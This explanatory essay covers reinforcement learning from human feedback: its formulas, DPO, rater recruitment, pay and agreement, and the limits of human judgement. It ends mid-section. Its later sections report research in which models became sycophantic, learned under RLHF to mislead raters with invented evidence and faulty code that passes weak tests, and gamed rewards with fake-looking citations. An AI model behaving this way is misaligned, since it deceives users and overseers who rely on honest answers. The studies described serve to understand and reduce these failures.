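# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its limits, and the case for repeating it with diverse raters

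## How models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards answers that people preferred when they compared or rated several of them. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. In a video game, the rule can use the score. Nobody has a satisfactory rule for "give a helpful reply", but most people can read two replies and say which they like better. In RLHF, people called raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions replace the hand-written rule.

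*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups who independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made it work with modern neural networks. Raters watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and picked the better clip. Feedback on less than 1% of what the program did was enough, and a person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had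 only imitated human summaries. In a larger version of the model, longer summaries explained about a third of the gain over imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to the varied requests that customers type. Raters preferred the answers of its model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. ChatGPT came out later that year, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits RLHF with making its success possible.

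### One round, step by step

Training does not start from nothing. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a very large body of text, and then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of these demonstrations and later did the rating. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. What follows is one round of RLHF proper, with the figures for InstructGPT:

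1. The developers gather prompts. Most came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model, and over 96% of the data was in English.
2. The current model answers each prompt several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. A rater chooses. In the simplest form, the preference comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four contains 6 comparisons, a ranking of nine contains 36.
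4. The developers fit the reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The rankings it learned from covered about 33,000 prompts.
5. The developers train the language model against that number. It answers some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part in this step.
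6. The trained model produces new answers, and these go to raters in the next round.

In practice, developers follow the cycle less strictly than the diagrams suggest. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at the same time, passing clips and judgements between them. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues write that developers can repeat the later steps indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons involved answers from the model before any reinforcement learning.

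### From choices to scores

Lambert illustrates what the reward model has to learn with a message from someone who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One answer bluntly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges their stress and suggests they run through it once and then let themselves rest. Neither answer is false, and no program could check which is right.

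The reward model gives each answer a score, r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the warm answer scores 1 point above the blunt one, the formula predicts that a rater will choose it 73% of the time. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

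Developers fit the reward model by working backwards through the formula, from raters' choices to scores. For each comparison, they compute a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the warm answer 1 point above the blunt one, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks the warm answer and 1.31 when the rater picks the blunt one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty over all comparisons. If 73 raters in 100 pick the warm answer, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1. The gap is the same whether the raters disagree with each other in that proportion or every rater is torn and has a 73% chance of picking the warm answer.

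The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Because only the difference counts, training treats a comparison between two bad answers the same way as one between two good answers. A rater who finds both answers unacceptable can't express that through the choice alone.

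The basic formula also doesn't allow for rater mistakes, since it predicts a unanimous choice when the gap is large enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps any prediction at 95%. Even well-fitted reward models are imprecise. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

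### Training against the score

The obvious next step would be to push the language model towards whatever scores highest. Developers hold it back with a second term, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the model it started from. For a single answer, it is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3 × β points of reward, where β is the weight given to the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into one stock answer and keeps its answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. When answers move far from that kind, the reward model's score can keep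 rising while people would judge the answers worse, which is called over-optimisation.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this objective, which shows how much β matters. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the warm and blunt answers are the only two, the starting model is equally likely to give either, and the warm one scores 1 point higher. The trained model then gives the warm answer about 52% of the time with β at 10, and 73% with β at 1. With β at 0.1, it gives the blunt answer only about one time in 22,000. A large β therefore keeps the model close to where it started, while a small β turns a mild preference into near-certainty and amplifies any mistake in the score in the same way.

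Nobody can compute the ideal model directly, because the rescaling covers every possible answer. The standard algorithm for approximating it is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many limited updates to the model. As a side effect of the training, Ouyang and colleagues' model got worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they reduced the decline by mixing in further training on ordinary text.

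Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be reversed to calculate, from a starting model and a trained model, the reward that would have led from one to the other. Only the gap in reward between two answers to a prompt matters, so the rescaling factor, which is the same for both, cancels. The gap can then be written in terms of the probabilities the two models give those answers. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, much as they would have trained the reward model. In tests on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it is also simpler to implement and more stable, and it keeps the KL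 penalty implicitly because the starting model stays in the formula. DPO uses the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose, so any flaws in the judgements pass directly into the model.

### Measuring agreement between raters

If the scores stand for what people prefer, it matters how often people agree. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters judging the same item give the same judgement. Raters choosing between two answers at random would still agree about half the time, and the percentage doesn't correct for this.

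Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

"By chance" means the disagreement that would result from shuffling the judgements at random among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the level of agreement that shuffling would give, and a negative value means that raters disagree systematically. The measure works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items. On a graded scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 7 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 6 and 7.

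Percent agreement and alpha can rank two groups of raters in opposite orders. The InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time, which is an alpha of about 0.45 if they chose the first and second answers equally often. Suppose two people check 100 answers for harmful content, and each flags 10, but only 3 of those are the same. They agree on 86 of the 100 answers, yet their alpha is only about 0.2, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree on most answers by chance. Neither measure shows why raters disagree, since carelessness, a vague instruction and a real difference in values can all produce the same figure.

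### What human preference data is still for

RLHF once made up nearly all of the training that developers gave a language model after its initial training on text. By 2026, in Lambert's account, it is one of three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest part, covers tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test. Preference training handles the rest, which Lambert describes as largely style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, like the differences between the two replies to the panicking speaker. It brings a smaller gain in ability.

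Model graders, AI models that judge answers in place of a human rater, also do some of this remaining work, usually by following rules that people write. It is hard to establish from outside how the work is divided between graders and people because, as Lambert notes, large companies often keep the leading research to themselves. People are still involved, though. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the workers who rank model outputs as the source of the "human preferences" that guide training. It adds that a project manager or the client who ordered the data often chooses which values to put first.

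This division of labour makes the raters matter more in one respect. Developers still ask people to judge tone, tact, when to refuse and how much to hedge, and these have no answer key that would expose a rater's mistakes, as a checkable task does.

### Where the process can fail

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the known problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the trained model, which it calls the policy. A short fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and policy together. The paper calls a problem "tractable" if developers could address it within RLHF by doing the work better. The rest are "fundamental", meaning that solving them would require a method other than RLHF, so developers must avoid them or compensate with other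 safeguards. The paper lists 23 problems, of which it classes 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental.

| Where the fault arises | Better practice can fix it | It needs another method |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative or poorly instructed raters; raters with harmful biases; raters who poison the data on purpose; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; a skewed choice of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; answers that mislead the rater; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between rich feedback and quick feedback |
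| Reward model | The difficulty and expense of testing it | One person's values do not fit a reward function; one reward function cannot represent a diverse society; wrong lessons from correct judgements; training that exploits an imperfect score |
| Trained model | Unstable training; weakness against hostile inputs; biases from the starting model; loss of variety | Failure in situations unlike the training; an incentive to gain power |
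| Reward model and trained model together | Errors that build up as each shapes the other's data; training too long on old judgements | None listed |

Casper and colleagues labelled the 23 problems tractable or fundamental by judgment rather than measurement. They give a reason for each label, usually in a sentence or two, and call the distinction soft. They consider five of the 23 marginal, including careless mistakes (tractable, although nobody can eliminate them) and the poor fit between one person's values and a reward function (fundamental, although better modelling helps). The entry on power rests mostly on theory about ideal agents. The labels also don't measure how much harm a problem does, so a fundamental problem may do less harm in practice than a tractable one that nobody fixes. Still, the distinction has held up reasonably well for tasks too hard for people to judge, a problem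 labelled fundamental because it needs a method other than RLHF. Part of the remedy since 2023 has been such a method, the automatic checking that Lambert describes, which works only on tasks that a program can check.

Two entries in the table have different implications for the proposal to widen the rater pool. Casper and colleagues classify unrepresentative raters as a tractable problem that can be addressed by choosing and training raters better. They classify the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function as a fundamental problem, one that limits AI alignment in general and not only RLHF. The standard reward model treats disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority prevails. Recruiting more kinds of people can change who the majority is, but it cannot give the minority a separate score as long as all judgements are combined into one. Casper and colleagues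 expect methods that model raters separately or combine their views more carefully to ease the problem, but not to solve it where groups hold conflicting views.

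## Who the raters are and how they are chosen

The need to widen a rater pool depends on who is already in it. The most detailed public descriptions of rater pools date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic published papers on how they had trained early versions of their assistants.

### OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found their 40 or so contractors on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they screened candidates in four ways:

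1. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

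The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The self-description couldn't be scored objectively, so the researchers made the final choice by judgement. The self-description was also the only part of the process that was meant to select for variety. The other parts favoured candidates who judged as the researchers did or wrote replies the researchers admired.

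Nineteen of the contractors, about half of the pool, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities, including Albanian and Zimbabwean, had one person each. Just over half described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. The form had no South Asian option, so some of the "Southeast Asian" respondents were probably from Bangladesh or India. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, one person changes each figure by about 5 percentage points.

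Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues surveyed 21 of the OpenAI raters who had compared Reddit summaries and found them more likely to be White and American than the later raters. They also argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, at least for tasks on which people might disagree.

Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT learned the preferences of its raters, the researchers themselves and OpenAI's customers. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, while customers wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they add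 that nobody can train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once.

During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A conscientious rater could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other during the evaluation simply because the instructions had changed.

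### Anthropic's raters

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relied mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people by the task. They invited US workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. About 20 of these workers produced around 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept the people who wrote varied and sophisticated ones. After similar light checks, they added freelancers from Upwork to form a "select" group of about 30, whom they talked to every day on Slack.

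Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not screen raters for agreement. The researchers checked raters' writing instead, which was easier, and guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples, the two matched about 63% of the time. The InstructGPT raters had a higher agreement rate, 73%, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI measured how often raters agreed with each other.

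Checking for good writing narrows a pool too, because it favours educated, fluent writers. Bai and colleagues also narrowed theirs by geography. They had tried MTurk's general and international workers and thought their data considerably worse, but they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

A larger group of MTurk workers spent most of their time on red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) counted 324 people in their red team, all in the United States. About two-thirds of those who answered the survey had a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the Census figures. White respondents were slightly over-represented.

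| | InstructGPT raters | Anthropic's select group | Anthropic's red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 19 of about 40 | 28 of about 30 | 115 of 324 |
| Recruited from | Upwork and Scale AI | MTurk (US) and Upwork | Mostly MTurk (US) |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 16% |
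| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Only one of the 47 people surveyed across the InstructGPT and select groups was 55 or older. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a dialogue model, reports a similar tilt towards younger adults, with people aged 25 to 34 over-represented among the 116 who judged answers for safety. It notes that these raters may not reflect the model's users, and suggests recruiting more broadly or applying a statistical correction.

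Headcounts also overstate how many people shape the data. In Ganguli and colleagues' red team, about 50 people carried out about 80% of the attacks. At the start of Anthropic's preference project, the 20 busiest workers each supplied around 4% of the data on average. A survey that counts every rater once can show a reasonable mix of people even when a few prolific raters, who may be much alike, make most of the choices. Paying by the task increases this imbalance. In Bai and colleagues' select group, MTurk workers, who had a reason to finish quickly, were about as numerous as Upwork freelancers, whom the researchers could pay by the hour. The MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

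### Why developers test for agreement

Bai and colleagues describe the usual way to check raters' work. Researchers carefully judge a small set of examples and treat their own answers as correct, or "golden". They mix these examples, unmarked, into everyone's work and compare each rater's answers with the golden ones. They also give some tasks to several raters to see whether they agree. These checks give raters a reason to move towards the golden answers, and new raters a reason to adopt the habits of experienced ones.

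Developers have good reasons to choose raters carefully. Raters who ignore the guidelines or click at random add noise to the reward model's scores, and those who misunderstand a rule repeat the same error. To save money, most InstructGPT comparisons used only one rater, so there was no second judgment to expose a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues also kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with the raters.

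The trouble is that an agreement test also removes people who read the guidelines carefully and hold a different view. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people apply to be raters, and 300 of them hold a minority view on the questions the test covers. The test has 10 contested items, and a candidate must match the researchers on at least 8. Majority-view candidates match on each item with probability 0.9, and minority-view candidates with probability 0.5. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of matching exactly 8, 9 and 10 times:

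- For a majority-view candidate: 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.930
- For a minority-view candidate: 0.044 + 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.055

About 651 of the 700 majority-view candidates pass, and about 16 of the 300 minority-view candidates. Minority-view candidates fall from 30% of applicants to about 2.5% of those who pass. A team of 40 drawn at random from those who pass would have one minority-view member on average, and more than a third of such teams would have none.

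Random clickers would also match the researchers on half of the items, so the test does not separate thoughtful candidates with minority views from people who aren't reading. Lowering the pass mark to 6 would raise the minority's share of the pool to about 14%, but would also let in 38% of the random clickers.

How many minority-view candidates a test excludes depends heavily on how many of its items are contested. Suppose the test keeps its 10 contested items and adds 30 on which everyone matches the researchers 95% of the time, with a pass mark of 30 out of 40. About 97% of minority-view candidates would pass, and their share of the pool would stay close to 30%. People who click at random would average 20 matches, and almost all of them would fail. A developer can therefore select careful raters while excluding few minority-view candidates by testing mainly on questions that have a clear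 answer.

Ouyang and colleagues don't say what proportion of their screening test was contested, so nobody can work out how far it narrowed the InstructGPT pool. They also hired raters from the same vendors without a screening test, and these raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened ones. So the test did not produce a visibly more uniform team. But the agreement rate covers all kinds of prompts, and raters marked only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as having sensitive content. If a team held nearly identical views on politics or religion, the overall rate would hardly show it.

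Agreement tests may also reduce variety by screening out raters who raise difficult topics. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried having raters review each other's conversations. Raters who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because good answers to hard questions are difficult to tell apart. Dropping the lowest scorers would have removed people who explored the subjects where judgement matters most. The researchers gave up on the scores and still trained an assistant that their raters preferred to earlier versions, which is some evidence that strict agreement checks aren't essential.

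### Raters in 2025 and 2026

The work has since grown and split into better-paid and worse-paid jobs. The technology news site 404 Media published two reports in September 2026, based on leaked documents and anonymous workers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read each user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise several answers. They are instructed to mark down flattery and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first and acknowledges that some gets through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

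Project Lily's raters sometimes see a summary of what the user has previously done with the chatbot. This helps with a problem Ouyang and colleagues had noted with InstructGPT, whose raters could only guess what the writer of a prompt intended. Báo Gia Lai's Vietnamese account of the same reporting, *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, adds that contractors score answers from 1 to 7 and that the guidelines change often and sometimes conflict. A rater in North America earned more than $50 an hour.

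Companies increasingly recruit raters and trainers for professional skill. Mercor, which supplies some of OpenAI's contractors, says it hires experts "for their expertise and judgement". According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), OpenAI and the company Handshake AI pay 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour under a project called Stagecraft. The freelancers come from hundreds of occupations, including soil science, music composition and commercial flying. They invent realistic work assignments, which two reviewers at Handshake and one at OpenAI check. One contractor told Business Insider, for *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026), that those involved knew they were "basically training AI to replace us". The freelancers mostly write tasks for the model and don't compare its answers,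 so the project widens the range of knowledge in the training more than the range of people whose preferences shape the model.

Hiring skilled people doesn't guarantee that their judgement reaches the model. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, a television worker describes grading an assistant's answers from 1 to 5 and writing a justification for each grade. The managers praised the team's creative minds but asked raters to copy the wording of the scoring guidelines into their justifications, since original language might confuse the model. This is one person's account of one project, but it shows that a company can hire people for their variety and then standardise their work.

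Many raters earn far less. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. At the median wage and hours, a worker who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn just under $12 an hour.

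The sample is small, and a union that campaigns on these conditions may attract the workers with the most to complain about. The sample also includes people who rate Google's search results, not just those who train chatbots. Still, the results contrast noticeably with 2022. Anthropic paid its red team at or above California's minimum wage, which was then also $15, and 17 of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey agreed that their pay was fair.

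Low pay and hurry affect raters' judgements. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli reproduces a newspaper investigation into GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers compare pairs of answers from Google's Gemini. One worker doubted the quality of her work as the time limits tightened. In May 2023, a worker at another contractor, Appen, told the US Congress in a letter that the pace would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". These are workers' impressions and do not measure how many wrong judgements the pace caused. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but that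 option suits raters with steady work better than those paid only for finished tasks.

### Raters who use chatbots

A rater in a hurry can also ask a chatbot for the answer. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors on OpenAI projects described rules against this, and two said companies had fired people for it. One of them claimed that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. None of this establishes how common the practice is, and reviewers may catch only a small part of the cases.

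Contractors who review others' work mostly have to guess whether it was done with AI. The documents tell them not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to reveal what made them suspicious. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. Reviewers may not use grammar checkers or AI translation either. That rule protects the data but probably makes the job harder for people who work in a second language. Some InstructGPT raters had used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they did not speak.

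Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The Bradley–Terry formula gives some support for that. If honest raters prefer one answer 73% of the time, its score is 1 point higher than the other's. If a tenth of the judgements are random, the share falls to about 71% and the gap to 0.88. If that tenth instead comes from saboteurs who reverse their real preference, the gap falls to 0.77. The answer honest raters prefer stays ahead until saboteurs supply half of the judgements.

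Chatbots pose a different problem, because their errors can all lean the same way. If a popular chatbot is biased towards long answers, every rater who consults it pushes the ratings towards length, and collecting more judgements doesn't cancel the error. The developer then counts what may be one model's output as the views of many people. This is especially damaging in a diverse pool, whose members were recruited for their different perspectives.

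### Users as raters, and what developers publish

Users give feedback too, most simply by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. They don't have to be recruited or paid, and unlike contractors, they know what they meant by the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) notes that people in 193 countries could give feedback on ChatGPT as of January 2024, and treats this as a significant gain in diversity over the InstructGPT contractors. The people who can click are probably more diverse, but those who do click choose themselves, and a click doesn't record their age, nationality or reason. Users also haven't read any guidelines, so a thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct, or only that it was pleasant.

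Outsiders can't tell how much weight such feedback carries. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the main sources of data from OpenAI's own products used to build its model as "Not disclosed" and gives OpenAI a score of 0 on that item. According to Báo Gia Lai, ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans share conversations for training unless the user turns this off, while the plans for businesses and schools leave it off by default. Even if OpenAI used every conversation it was allowed to, the data would therefore come disproportionately from individual users who had left sharing on.

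As a result, the public knows more about 40 contractors in 2022 than about the thousands who came after them. Journalists can find out a project's headcount, its instructions and one worker's hourly pay, but they can't easily learn the ages and nationalities of a whole pool, the share of applicants who fail its tests, how often its raters agree, or how much of the data comes from the busiest few. Those figures have to come from the developer, which could collect most of them from a short anonymous survey and its own records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022.

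## What a single human judgement can and cannot measure

RLHF treats a rater's choice between two answers as a report of which one is better. The report can be wrong because the rater misses an error or is swayed by a confident or flattering answer. The rater may also have no settled preference and make one up because the task requires a choice, or may understand a word like "helpful" differently from the person who wrote the guidelines. In every case the reward model receives the same kind of data, one answer marked as better than another, so the data don't show which judgements are sound.

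### Errors that raters miss

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers measured how often people miss a known flaw. Some raters wrote short summaries of one aspect of a text, each with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other raters then listed every fault they could find. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and raters had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as the task required. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and 45% of the time when they could also look through eight criticisms written by a model.

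Raters probably catch ordinary mistakes more often than flaws that someone has tried to hide. But the researchers saw a similar pattern in summaries written by their model, which had no planted flaws. Unaided raters found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7. Raters who saw the model's criticisms found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. A rater who sees eight suggestions might accept bad ones, so the people who had planted the flaws checked the criticisms of their own summaries. They judged 71% of the criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when raters had none, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others.

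The problem may grow as models improve. Raters found no fault in over 30% of answers from the most capable models, compared with under 15% from the weakest. Part of this difference is real improvement, but part may be mistakes that are harder to spot, and the raters' verdicts alone can't separate the two.

### Answers that persuade without being right

A wrong answer can win a rater's preference by flattering them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

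To find out whether raters had encouraged this, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from the labels. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

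A small β would magnify even this slight preference. Suppose agreeing with the user gives an answer a 56% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical one, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The ideal trained model gives the agreeable answer 56% of the time when β is 1, but 92% of the time when it is 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to users who stated one of 266 common misconceptions. They compared a flat correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the flat correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher 45% of the time. Five human raters judged each pair, and they also tended to prefer the explained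 correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the people who held the misconception, so the test measures how well raters resist a persuasive argument more than how well they resist flattery. Users who already hold the belief might do worse.

The researchers had prompted a model to write those persuasive answers and picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce misleading answers when nobody asked for them. They used two tasks with known solutions: two-choice questions about a long passage, and programming problems. For the questions, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model against one of two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar answers without a time limit,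 and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

They then recruited 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to the questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The raters had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

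| | Change in answers approved | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

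Raters approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct. With the reward model from untimed judgements, raters did worse than they would have by guessing. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's, so they weren't trying less hard. When answering questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and no longer contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the rater caught the earlier model's faulty program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%.

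People usually notice over-optimisation by reading the answers, but in the study by Wen and colleagues, reading the answers made the training look successful. When the researchers trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, and few people can read that much in three minutes. The experiment therefore measures judgement under time pressure, which many of the data workers surveyed in the United States also reported. The models were small, and developers can now train on program tests or answer keys for tasks like these. The result matters more where nobody has an answer key, as with references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the references to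 tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that preference collection usually skips this laborious step.

### How much of the sycophancy comes from raters

Two studies from 2026 suggest that raters are less responsible for models' tendency to agree with users than a common explanation implies. Many researchers repeated that explanation after 2023, saying that RLHF teaches models to agree because raters like agreement.

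Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta objected in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreeing with someone is a fault only when they are wrong. They had a model grader record whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human experts on about 92% of test cases. The researchers applied it to comparisons from Anthropic, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, which asked raters in five countries to choose between four answers. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

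| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
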